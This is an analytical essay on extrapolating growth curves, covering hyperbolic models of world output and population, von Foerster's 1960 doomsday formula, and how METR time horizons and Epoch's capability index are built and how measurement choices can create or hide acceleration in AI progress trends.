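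That margin is much too large. The formula assumes 54 independent errors, but Hanson describes fluctuations around his curve that last 500 to 1,500 years, so neighbouring observations share much of their error. His hyperbola also had to cover two million years with one set of parameters, so its poor fit is weak evidence against a hyperbola that starts in 10,000 BCE.

A break date needs a heavier penalty than an ordinary parameter, because trying every possible date and keeping the best makes random noise more likely to be mistaken for a jump. In a likelihood-ratio test for a change in one parameter, the 5% threshold of 3.84 holds only if the researcher fixed the date in advance. It rises to between 8 and 9 if the researcher searched the middle 70% of the record. Taking the date from history books does not fully solve this, because historians also knew when growth had taken off.

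Forecasting data not used to fit the model avoids much of the argument about penalties. In the next table, the smooth curve is the regression of growth on size, refitted for each forecast using only earlier periods. The steady-era forecast is average growth since the start of the current era, which began in 10,000 BCE for the first two rows and 1820 for the last.

| Period | Recorded growth | Smooth curve | Steady era |
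|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–1820 | 0.31% | 0.11% | 0.04% |
| 1820–1950 | 1.5% | 0.24% | 0.05% |
| 1950–2019 | 3.8% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Every forecast is too low. The smooth curve comes closer in the first two periods and ties in the third, but repeating the previous period's growth rate (0.17%, 0.31% and 1.5%) would have done at least as well each time.

Steady growth predicts more recent decades better than Roodman's curve does. Growth averaged 4.4% a year from 1950 to 1980. As a forecast for each of the four periods after 1980, that figure misses by 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points. Roodman's curve misses by 0.8 to 3.6 points, even though he fitted it to those same decades. Which model predicts better therefore depends on whether the test period contains a large acceleration, and there have been very few of those to test on.

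A fair test also requires the jump model to forecast the jumps. A model of steady eras fitted in 1700 would not have included an industrial era. To give the growth of the next two centuries any reasonable probability, it would have needed to specify the chance of a new era beginning and a range of possible growth rates for that era. Adding the industrial era afterwards and comparing the fits gives the model credit for something it did not predict.

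Hanson ran one test on unseen data, fitting his models to figures up to 1900 and forecasting growth over the twentieth century. The sum of four exponentials predicted a 35-fold increase and the blend a 22-fold increase; the actual increase was 37-fold. The first result is impressive, but industry was already well under way by 1900, so the test covered the continuation of a transition and not the arrival of a new one. He does not report how a hyperbola would have done.

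### Whether another jump is coming

A model of separate eras predicts steady growth only until the next era begins. Hanson's version predicts a sharper acceleration than most hyperbolas do before their final years. In his blended model, the doubling time halved between 7.2 and 7.9 times at each change of mode. Halving the industrial era's 6.3-year doubling time that many times again gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

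To estimate when the next growth mode would arrive, Hanson assumed that the industrial mode would produce as many doublings of output as an earlier mode had. If that earlier mode is farming or hunting, the next mode should have arrived by 1976 or 1996. If it is the growth of animal brains, which he treats as the mode before hunting, the next mode arrives in 2072. A different way of counting gives dates from 2067 to 2120. In his illustration, a new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, and within six years the economy grows by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years.

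Two of the dates had already passed when he published them, and the doubling time rests on three ratios, one of which compares hunters with animal brains. In the abstract of a later version, he writes that the evidence "weakly suggests" a mode that doubles in days. *A note on historical economic growth*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, accepts the extrapolation as a reasonable best guess but acknowledges no strong reason for growth modes to follow any pattern.

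Garfinkel thinks that even if growth rose in two separate jumps rather than smoothly, a simple estimate from past frequency should put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%, though below what a hyperbola would imply. Davidson also thinks growth could rise again, but he does not choose a model. Income per person in the leading economies has long grown steadily, but growth has risen greatly before, and without understanding why, he would neither rule out another rise nor confidently expect one.

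The chance of another jump in the next century depends on whether it accumulates with years or with doublings of output. Two jumps in 12,000 years imply a chance of about 1.7% per century. But world output has doubled only 15.5 times over that period, and at 3.5% annual growth it would double five more times in the next century. At a rate of two jumps per 15.5 doublings, the chance of another within those five is about 48%. If we count only the Industrial Revolution, because the record starts at roughly the beginning of farming, the chance falls to about 28%.

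## Checking how far the predicted date moves, and whether to extrapolate

In Roodman's preferred fit, the median year in which world output reaches infinity is 2047. He refitted the model to different data to see how much that date depended on his choices. The table gives the scale exponent B and the median date for each version. The time left until output reaches infinity is 1/(B·g), where g is the current growth rate, so B and the date imply a growth rate for the final year of data. The table compares this implied rate with average growth over the last decade of that data.

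| Data | B | Median date | Implied growth in final year | Recorded growth, last decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World output from 10,000 BCE, ten-yearly after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 | 6.5% | 3.5% |
| From 10,000 BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 | 4.3% | 3.5% |
| From 1,000,000 BCE, ten-yearly after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 | 7.2% | 3.5% |
| From 1,000,000 BCE, annual after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 | 4.7% | 3.5% |
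| Preferred, early figures scaled down | 0.49 | 2050 | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Preferred, early figures scaled up | 0.62 | 2043 | 6.8% | 3.5% |
| Preferred, stopped in 2000 | 0.60 | 2031 | 5.4% | 3.0% |
| De Long's series, stopped in 2000 | 0.52 | 2022 | 8.8% | – |
| World population | 0.56 | 2175 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| World income per person | 1.70 | 2028 | 6.5% | 2.4% |

B is positive in every row, and even the lowest estimate, 0.43, is ten standard errors above zero. The test against exponential growth gives a statistic between 39 and 63 for each of the first four rows, far above the 5% threshold of 3.84. A single jump in growth would also produce a positive B, so finding one in every row doesn't show that the acceleration was smooth.

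The predicted date is much less stable. It varies by 32 years across the first four rows, which use the same underlying figures and differ only in where the series starts and how often it samples the years since 1950. The standard error of the preferred date is only 8 years because it doesn't account for such choices.

Errors in the ancient data move the predicted date surprisingly little. Roodman scaled each figure down and then up by its HYDE error range, which changes output in 10,000 BCE by a factor of 2.7 and output in 2000 by 1%. The predicted date moved by three or four years. His projection starts from output in 2019, so the ancient figures affect it only through the estimated parameters. But he moved all the figures in the same direction, so this doesn't test the effect of an error at a single date, such as 1 CE.

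Using annual data after 1950 shifts the predicted date by more, from 2047 to 2073. These data give more weight to decades in which growth did not speed up, so the fitted curve rises more slowly.

The model fitted to income per person predicts that income will reach infinity in 2028, with a standard error of only 5 years, smaller than the preferred fit's. That precision is misleading. When the same model starts from income in 10,000 BCE, its median path reaches infinity by 6822 BCE, almost nine thousand years before 2028. With an error that large about the past, the model gives no reason to trust its 2028 date.

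### Why the date moves so much

The date depends on current growth as well as on B. In Roodman's data, output grew by 2.9% in 2019. With B at 0.55 and growth near 3%, the time left is 1/(0.55 × 0.03), or about 60 years, which puts the singularity around 2080. A date of 2047 leaves only 28 years, which requires growth of about 6.5% in 2019. (His growth equation without shocks gives about 7%, because the shocks slightly delay the median date.)

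The next table applies the rule to other combinations, counting from 2019.

| B | Date if growth is 3% | Date if growth is 3.5% | Date if growth is 6.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 2097 | 2085 | 2055 |
| 0.55 | 2080 | 2071 | 2047 |
| 0.63 | 2072 | 2064 | 2043 |

Changing the current growth rate from 3% to 6.5% moves the predicted date by 29 to 42 years, while changing B across its whole range moves it by 12 to 25 years. The disagreement about the date is therefore mostly about how fast the economy is growing now, which statisticians can measure directly. Roodman's model does not use that measurement because it projects from the size of the economy.

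If growth stays at 3%, the rule always puts the singularity 60 years away. On a true hyperbola, the time left would shrink by one year every year. Roodman's fit to data up to 2000 put the singularity 31 years away, and his fit to data up to 2019 put it 28 years away, so the time left shrank by only three years over 19 years.

De Long's series gave a predicted date of 2022, which has passed. World output would have to grow by 8.7% in 2026 to stay on course for the predicted date of 2047. The fastest growth in any year since 1950 in Roodman's data is 7.3%, in 1964.

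### The forecast for 13 November 2026

One well-known forecast of this kind has now reached its date. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, leaving out those they suspected of copying one another. They fitted

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent of 0.99 corresponds to a B of 1.01. The paper says that they estimated all three constants, including the date, by least squares, contrary to Roodman's guess.

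The fit was close, with a typical error of about 7%. The predicted date was 2026.87, which falls in mid-November, with an error range of 5.5 years either way. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen as saying that the exact day was a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday. As Time magazine reported when the paper came out, von Foerster did not expect the population to become infinite.

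The paper made a serious argument for trusting the extrapolation. By its calculations, Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The 1960 forecast extended only 4% beyond the last data point, so the paper gave its own predicted date a margin of error of about ten years.

That 4% is measured in years, but the forecast extends much further when measured in doublings. Population doubled about 4.1 times between 1 CE and 1958, and the formula predicts another 3.2 doublings by 2020, to 26.6 billion people. The actual population in 2020 was a little under 8 billion.

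The next table compares the formula with the population figures in Roodman's series.

| Year | Population by the formula (billions) | Recorded population (billions) | Growth by the formula | Recorded growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 | 5.9% | 1.2% |
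| 2019 | 23.2 | 7.6 | 12.6% | 1.1% |

For the first fifteen years, the formula's predictions were too low. Recorded population growth peaked at 2.1% around 1971 and fell below the formula's growth rate around 1975. By then the population was 13% larger than the formula predicted, so the predicted population took almost two more decades to overtake the actual one.

This explains why accounts of the forecast disagree about when it failed. Slate Star Codex's *1960*, a 2019 essay, says that population left the hyperbolic path in 1961, which is too early by either measure. Umpleby's 1987 article in *Science* was titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The historian Alan MacEachern, whom Gibbs quotes, says that the equation began to lose accuracy around 1993, while Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says that population was still ahead of schedule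 in 1994. Those later dates are about right for the total population. But growth had stopped following the formula by the mid-1970s, so anyone who checked only the total would have missed the failure for nearly twenty years.

TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) reports that adding United Nations figures up to 2023 also weakens Kremer's finding that larger populations grow faster, and that the few new observations matter a lot because they include the largest populations on record. Kremer's slope of 0.52 percentage points per billion people implies growth of about 4% a year at the 2019 population, but actual growth was 1.1%.

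Even so, a hyperbola fitted to the right centuries gives a date close to the original. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko examined data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found a hyperbolic period beginning around 1700. Extrapolated, that curve reaches infinity in 2030 and implies that population would have been growing by 14% a year in 2023. Roodman's fit for population gives a date of 2175 because it also has to account for the slowdown.

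### How people and ideas sped each other up

The 1960 paper attributes the acceleration to communication. It argues that communication lets people act like a single player in a game against nature, and that a larger group plays better.

Later economists described the mechanism more specifically. More people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and higher output feeds more people, who have still more ideas. Davidson calls this the ideas feedback loop.

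A small model shows how this loop determines B. Let A be the level of technology and P the population, and suppose technology grows at the rate

c·P·A^(−β)

where c is a constant and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. If β is zero, each person adds as much to the growth rate of technology as ever. Suppose also that whenever technology improves by 1%, the world can feed m% more people, and that population soon rises to that limit. Population then grows m times as fast as technology, and substituting for A gives

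B = 1 − β/m

When β is zero, B is 1, as Kremer assumed. If ideas get harder to find, B is lower, but growth still accelerates as long as β is less than m.

Ideas seem to be getting harder to find. Roodman cites an estimate of 3.1 for β, based on American data. At that value, the loop accelerates only if doubling technology lets the world feed more than eight times as many people. This is more plausible than it sounds, because a larger population also builds more tools and trains more workers, so only natural resources stay fixed. In Roodman's illustrative economy, natural resources have a weight of one-tenth in production, so m is 10 and B is 0.69.

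If higher output no longer leads to more births, and population grows at a rate n that doesn't depend on technology, then growth in technology stops accelerating and settles at a steady rate of n/β. If it were faster, the difficulty of finding new ideas would rise faster than the number of people looking for them, and growth would slow. If population stops growing, growth in technology gradually falls toward zero.

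The demographic transition, the fall in birth rates as countries grew richer, broke the loop in this way. Davidson dates the break to about 1880, and Slate Star Codex to about 1960. Davidson's date is for the richest economies, which produced most new technology. In much of the rest of the world, medicine, sanitation and better food supplies were lowering death rates while birth rates stayed high, so world population growth kept accelerating for another ninety years. The 1960 formula therefore fitted world population well, long after the link from income to births had broken in the richest countries.

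Worldwide, births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to United Nations figures that Roodman cites. This is close to the drop that von Foerster and colleagues had called for. They wrote that holding the population steady would require roughly halving the birth rate and reducing the average family to just over two children. They thought the necessary control mechanism, which they called a "peoplo-stat", would be extraordinarily difficult to establish, and they listed proposals such as heavy taxes on larger families.

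Cohen criticizes von Foerster for not allowing for people choosing to have fewer children. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, defends von Foerster's paper, arguing that its discussion expects some limit to keep population in check. Both are partly right. The discussion does consider smaller families, but mainly as a result of deliberate policy, and the equation does not allow for falling birth rates.

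### Whether AI could restore the loop

In his report, Davidson asks whether gross world product could grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100, which he calls explosive growth. His main argument is that AI could take over the role population used to play. If AI systems can substitute very effectively for people in both production and research, higher output pays for more AI systems, which produce more ideas and raise output again, a loop that falling birth rates would not interrupt.

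Slate Star Codex describes the same possibility as a way to convert money into researchers. Food once did this by feeding a larger population, but industrial machines did not, because "tractors can't invent things". In the comments, the blog's author, Scott Alexander, adds that research has to keep speeding up as people spend more on it, so an AI tool that doubles a researcher's output does not restore the loop if a second copy adds nothing.

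Davidson also argues from models that economists built to explain modern steady growth, many of which predict explosive growth if capital can replace labour. Suppose machines can do every job, so output equals technology times the stock of machines. If that stock is worth three years of output, people reinvest a quarter of output, and 3% of machines wear out each year, the stock grows by 25%/3 − 3%, or 5.3% a year. Doubling technology raises this to 13.7%, and quadrupling it raises it to 30%. Growth therefore accelerates as technology improves, even if technology improves slowly and steadily.

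Extending the historical trend supports the same conclusion. In Roodman's data, growth first passed 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. With B at 0.55, an economy growing at 3% takes about 55 years to reach 30%, by which time output has risen 66-fold. Explosive growth would then arrive in about 2074 if we start from actual growth in 2019, or in about 2041 if we start from the 6.5% that Roodman's preferred date implies for that year.

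The strongest evidence against extrapolating a super-exponential trend is the steady growth of American income per person. Davidson sees the Great Depression as the only real exception since 1870, and if anything growth has slowed lately. This record is also more accurate than the ancient figures, and more relevant to the next few decades.

Economists have mostly extrapolated the steady trend. In the most thorough survey Davidson found, every expert was at least 90% confident that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. Their mean forecast was 2.1%. But the experts were given growth figures only for the twentieth century, and the survey did not mention AI or cover outcomes they considered less than 10% likely. On average, they rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10. Their answers are good evidence about the most likely outcome but weak evidence about the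 chance of an extreme one.

Steady growth since 1870 does not show whether AI would restore the loop, because machines could not replace researchers during that period. It is evidence against expecting acceleration without such a change. Davidson lists other objections that apply more directly to AI. When he wrote in 2021, no sector of the economy had shown explosive growth. Research may yield less and less as ideas become harder to find, and a few tasks that AI cannot do might hold back everything else. Growth accelerates in the machine economy above because no input is fixed. If some essential work still needs people, their number limits output as land once did.

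Davidson concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain, and he considers stagnation highly plausible. The number of researchers has grown exponentially over the past 80 years while growth in income per person has only held steady, so slower population growth could slow income growth too. Based on the two historical trends alone, he would give more weight to steady growth in near-term forecasts and to acceleration in longer-term ones.

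This is reasonable, but how well the curves fit justifies only the short-range part. A fit to past data can measure how strongly growth once rose with the size of the economy. Whether growth will rise that way again depends on how far AI can replace human researchers, which we can't learn from world output data that ends in 2019.

### What a fitted singularity means

Output cannot become infinite, so any model that predicts infinite output must fail before the singularity date. Johansen and Sornette, whom Roodman quotes, say that singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". Near the singularity, a factor that the model could safely leave out earlier becomes too important to ignore.

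Roodman suggests three things his model leaves out. It assumes people reinvest output instantly and continuously, which is a good approximation when growth is 1% a year but perhaps not when it is 1% an hour. Correcting this stops output from reaching infinity, but it still becomes enormous. The model also holds investment behaviour fixed, although people would surely change how much they saved and consumed if the economy were growing explosively. And it leaves out the physical limits on production, which ultimately depends on energy from the sun and the earth's interior.

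Roodman explored the last of these with a simulated economy that uses up natural resources as it produces. Resources slowly replenish themselves, which at first brings the explosion forward by about a thousand years. As output surges, it depletes the resources and then crashes to zero. The feedback that produces a singularity in the simpler model thus produces a boom and a collapse in this one. He therefore thinks that predicting infinite output is not enough reason to reject every model with accelerating growth. He takes the infinities as a sign that the world economy is less stable than traditional growth theory suggests, and that it could either grow enormously or collapse.

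Population shows a third possibility, in which the regime changed through a gradual slowdown that began about fifty years before the predicted date. Even if families had not become smaller, the formula could not have held until 2026. Slate Star Codex points out that population can at most double in each generation. With 25-year generations, that caps growth at about 2.8% a year, a limit the formula passes in 1991. A singularity date is therefore an upper limit on how long a trend can last, and a known constraint on growth can lower that limit by decades. Nobody knows of an equally clear limit on the growth rate of an economy in which machines do the work.

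## Building a series of AI capability that a curve can be fitted to

AI capability has no obvious unit, unlike world output, which is measured in dollars, or population, which is measured in people. METR measures capability by the length of task an AI model can complete, while Epoch AI combines many benchmark scores into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In both cases, each point on the graph is an estimate from a statistical model, whose assumptions can make the trend more or less curved.

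### From human timings to a time horizon

METR starts by timing how long people take to complete tasks. The suite it introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take about a second and none takes more than 30 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so successes in 1 hour and 4 hours give 2 hours. Fithian reports that METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's value instead.

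An AI model then attempts each task several times, usually six or eight, and a program scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

The odds of success on a task, p/(1 − p), are (h/t)^β, where p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. METR estimates h and β separately for each AI model. The time horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is one half, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

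*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), an early version of METR's original paper, found that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a fifth as long as their time horizon. For a model with a time horizon of 60 minutes, that is a 12-minute task. An 80% success rate means odds of 4, so 5^β = 4 and β is 0.86. On this curve, the model has a 64% chance of succeeding at a 30-minute task, 36% at a 2-hour task and 14% at an 8-hour task.

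These percentages average over very different tasks. When METR put GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts at one task therefore add less information than independent attempts would. Fithian calculates that about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all passes or all fails if attempts were independent, but 83% actually are.

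*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* describes the last stage, in which METR regresses the logarithm of the time horizon on the release date by ordinary least squares. This gives every AI model the same weight, so Claude Opus 4.6, whose 95% range spans 3.6 doublings, counts as much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose range spans 1.7.

The logistic shape sometimes fits badly. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of tasks lasting 1 to 2 hours, yet its estimated time horizon was 59 minutes, because it failed every task lasting 2 to 4 hours. Failures on very easy tasks distort the fit in the opposite direction, by raising the estimate. When METR tested this by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was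 strictly better. The original failures had made the fitted curve shallower, so it dropped to 50% at a longer task length, and the suite has too few very long tasks to correct this.

The 80% time horizon has grown at a similar pace to the 50% horizon, but METR says that the two are not fully independent estimates. Both are calculated from the same two parameters, h and β, so better results on very long tasks can lower the 80% figure.

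### One ability score from many benchmarks

The ECI uses item-response theory, a set of statistical methods that use test answers to estimate people's ability and the questions' difficulty together. Fithian notes that METR's method can be seen as a version of the same theory. METR ties ability to the time humans take to do tasks, whereas Epoch AI ties it to nothing outside the benchmarks. The ECI can therefore combine many benchmarks for which nobody has timed humans, but its scores are harder to interpret.

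In the simplest item-response model, the share of questions that an AI model gets right, p, depends only on the gap between its ability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = C − D

Nobody observes C or D, so a computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that come closest to reproducing all the scores at once. An example with three invented AI models and two invented benchmarks shows how this works.

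| AI model | Score on easy benchmark | Score on hard benchmark | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 5% | 0 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| C | 98% | 73% | 4 |

If we set A's ability to zero, the easy benchmark's difficulty is also zero, because A gets half of it right. B's 88% on that benchmark corresponds to log odds of 2, so B's ability is 2. B's log odds on the hard benchmark are −1, so that benchmark's difficulty is 3. C's log odds there are 1, so C's ability is 4. This calculation doesn't use C's score on the easy benchmark. B's scores on both benchmarks link A to C, and such links let an index compare AI models that have no benchmark in common.

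Scores on the easy benchmark rise by 38 points and then by 10, so on that benchmark alone progress appears to be slowing. Scores on the hard one rise by 22 points and then by 46, so there progress appears to be speeding up. The two steps are equal on the ability scale.

A bad link can change this result. Suppose B's developer had trained it on questions like those in the easy benchmark, and this raised its score there from 88% to 95%. B's ability would come out at 2.9 and the hard benchmark's difficulty at 3.9. If C took only the hard benchmark, its ability would be 4.9. The steps would then be 2.9 and 2, so steady progress would look like a slowdown. A real index has many links, so one bad score distorts the result less, but fewer links are useful near the frontier, where only the hardest benchmarks still separate the best AI models.

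### How the scale changes the verdict

Suppose the best AI models in four successive years have time horizons of 1, 4, 16 and 64 minutes. The table shows these four models on four scales.

| Scale | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Yearly gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 3, 12, 48 |
| Doublings since year 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Doublings, squared | 0 | 4 | 16 | 36 | 4, 12, 20 |
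| Square root of doublings | 0 | 1.4 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.4, 0.6, 0.4 |

All four scales rank the models in the same order, but progress is steady on one, speeds up on two and slows down on the other. For time horizons, a reason to prefer the first two rows is that minutes are a real unit, so the growth rate has a definite meaning. If the scores only rank the models, the data give no reason to prefer any row, and a researcher can create or remove acceleration by changing the scale.

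An item-response index is somewhat better than a bare ranking, because equal steps in ability multiply the odds of success on a given question by equal amounts. But this definition of an equal step is a convention. A model that replaces every ability with its exponential, and adjusts the success curve to match, predicts exactly the same scores.

The index's percentage growth rate means nothing either, because its zero is arbitrary. A rise from 130 to 143 is 10%, but subtracting 100 from every score turns the same progress into a rise from 30 to 43, or 43%. A straight line stays straight when the scale is shifted or stretched, so Epoch AI can reasonably ask whether the ECI now gains more points per year than it used to. If it does, the log odds of success are rising faster. This is a weaker finding than super-exponential growth in world output, because output has a unit.

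Time horizons also have a scale problem. METR fits its curve on the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. This is roughly true except between 2 and 30 minutes, where Fithian found that difficulty barely rises. Suppose each doubling of human time adds one unit of difficulty, except between 2 and 32 minutes, where it adds a quarter of a unit, and that ability rises by one unit every six months. The time horizon then takes a year to go from 30 seconds to 2 minutes, six months to go from 2 minutes to 32, and another year to reach about 2 hours. The doubling time drops from 6 months to 1.5 and returns to 6, even though ability rises at a constant rate.

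Fithian's more flexible curves predicted results on unseen tasks better than a straight-line version did on all 12 measures tried. They changed the time horizons most for AI models between 2 and 15 minutes, in some cases beyond METR's 95% ranges. When Fithian plotted the ability scores directly, rescaled to fit METR's axis, they almost matched METR's time horizons, and more closely than the improved time horizons did. The flat stretch is short, and an ability score depends on results across the whole suite, so assuming a straight line did little harm to the estimates of ability. But METR's graph may then be closer to an ability index labelled in hours than to a record of task lengths. In that case, a straight trend on it is evidence of steady progress in ability, though the growth in hours could still have been uneven. Fithian does not dispute the exponential growth that METR found, but warns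 that the relationship could go flat or steep again for tasks longer than any in the suite.

### From seven months to 3.6

METR reported in March 2025 that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR checked this in its early paper by leaving out the shortest tasks and fitting only the data from 2023 to 2025, which gave a growth rate within 11% of the longer trend.

In August, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, down from 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. In January 2026 METR revised its suite, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and updating 53. The revision changed recent doubling times but not the long-run one.

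| AI models fitted | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

The top right figure includes the three pre-2023 results that METR carried over.

The estimated growth rate at the bottom right of the table is 2.2 times the rate at the top left. On the original tasks, starting in 2024 instead of 2019 raises the rate by a factor of 1.8. Switching to the revised tasks, with the start kept at 2024, raises it by a further factor of 1.2. This second increase cannot be a speed-up in AI, because the AI models were largely the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so the revised suite measures something slightly different.

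This effect can be strong for individual models. The revision cut the time horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, and raised GPT-5's from 138 minutes to 214. The two time horizons were 4.0 doublings apart in the original figures and are 5.9 apart in the revised ones. The models were released 640 days apart, so the revision alone shortened the doubling time between them from 159 days to 109. The estimates for these two models changed more than most, which is why the overall trend changed less.

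METR also switched to different software for running the tests, but this mattered less. On the revised tasks, the three AI models that METR ran with both the old and new software had nearly the same time horizons.

The factor of 1.8 is better evidence of a real speed-up because the tasks did not change, but it is based on few AI models. With a few more models, METR later estimated a doubling time of 109 days for the period since 2024. That is shorter than ryan_greenblatt's figure for either 2024 or 2025, although his figures also came from METR's original tasks. A fit to a short period also uses only part of the suite, because short tasks determine the time horizons of old AI models and long tasks determine those of new ones. If the human times for long tasks are too high, recent growth looks too fast even when the suite stays the same.

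In the latest estimate, from November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that time horizons were doubling about every 110 days (3.6 months). That is 1.8 times as fast as the 196-day doubling time since 2019, but about a fifth slower than the 89 days that METR gave in January for AI models since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that the update added much longer tasks than the original suite had, as well as more open-ended ones. Because the tasks changed, neither comparison isolates a change in AI progress.

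METR's headline figure was a doubling every seven months, and four months was its estimate for recent models only. Newsroom America says that the original graph showed a doubling every four months, which would make 3.6 months almost no change. The essay *METR Time Horizons* described the January revision as growth of about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. Tenfold a year is a doubling about every 110 days, or 3.6 months, so by that reading the pace stayed the same between January and November.

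A clean test would run the same AI models on both sets of tasks and fit the trend over the same years. This gets harder over time because companies withdraw old models. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models in January, partly for this reason.

### Errors that shift the trend and errors that bend it

Suppose the recorded time horizon is related to the true one by

ln h (recorded) = a + k·ln h (true)

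The constant a only moves the line up or down. If k differs from 1, the growth rate is wrong by the same proportion at every date, but a straight trend stays straight. An error can create a bend only if it affects one part of the range differently from the rest in a way that does not fit this formula.

Most doubts about what the time horizon means concern its level rather than its growth rate. METR's human times are closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone familiar with the project, so they probably overstate how long an expert takes. The choice of domain affects the level even more. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that time horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning, a gap of five to seven doublings, but were growing at similar rates. The time horizon for self-driving grew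 more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year.

ErnestScribbler's check in November 2026 looked mainly at the human times, which METR treats as exact, and at the failed human attempts, which METR ignores. ErnestScribbler found that counting the failures raises time horizons by 28 to 47%, and that allowing for uncertainty in the human times widens the ranges by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the time horizons by 1.2 doublings, or about eight months of progress at the pace since 2019. The doubling time stayed within 10% of the original in every variation.

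This is good evidence that the average growth rate is about right, but a series can change shape while keeping the same average growth rate. For lack of data, the check also left out the possibility that METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short compared with those for short tasks, k is below 1, and the true doubling time is shorter than METR's. If the bias began only with tasks of an hour or more, it would also make recent growth look slower than it was, and could hide an acceleration.

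Several known errors mainly affect the time horizons estimated for the newest AI models. Until March 2026, METR's software included a penalty on steep success curves, which METR later called a mistake. The penalty made every fitted curve slightly too shallow, which raised the time horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. Removing it cut recent time horizons by up to 20%, or 0.3 of a doubling. The January doubling times predate this correction. If the full 20% cut applied to the newest model and none to the oldest, the 89-day doubling time would become about 93 days.

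Errors in the human times are a larger problem at the top of the range. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of 4. The longest recorded times are therefore likely to be overestimates, just as the top scorers in an exam are likely to have been lucky. This inflates the time horizons of AI models near the top of the suite. Using simulations, METR found that the effect was small for models before Opus 4.5 but could be large for Opus 4.6.

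| Change to the analysis | Opus 4.6 time horizon | Change in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 hours | – |
| Treat all tasks under 15 minutes as passed | 9 hours | −0.4 |
| Correct for noise in human times | 7.6 hours | −0.7 |
| Leave out publicly available tasks | 7.2 hours | −0.7 |

The last row depends on a handful of tasks. Opus 4.6 did especially well on a few public machine-learning problems, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR does not treat any of these figures as a better estimate than 12 hours. For the noise correction, it could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60%.

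Changes of this size matter a lot at the end of a short record. Cotra puts Opus 4.5 at about 5 hours and says Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later. Going from 5 hours to 12 in that time is a doubling every 2 months, which suggests a sharp acceleration. If the right figure for Opus 4.6 is 7.6 hours and Opus 4.5 stays at 5, the doubling time is 4.1 months, which is slower than the 3.6 months METR reported in November.

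METR calculates the ranges around its time-horizon estimates by resampling tasks and attempts, which does not account for errors in the human task times. In January it raised the number of tasks lasting at least 8 hours from 14 to 31, and the upper end of Opus 4.5's range fell from 4.4 times its central estimate to 2.3 times. But only 5 of the 31 tasks have measured human times, down from 6 of the 14. The extra tasks therefore reduced the reported uncertainty by more than they reduced the real uncertainty.

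Selecting only the best AI models can also add curvature to the trend. A model that seems to set a record is more likely than average to have an estimate that is too high by chance. If all estimates were equally noisy, this would raise the whole line by a similar amount. But METR's estimates have become noisier near the top of its task suite, so selection probably inflates recent records more than early ones.

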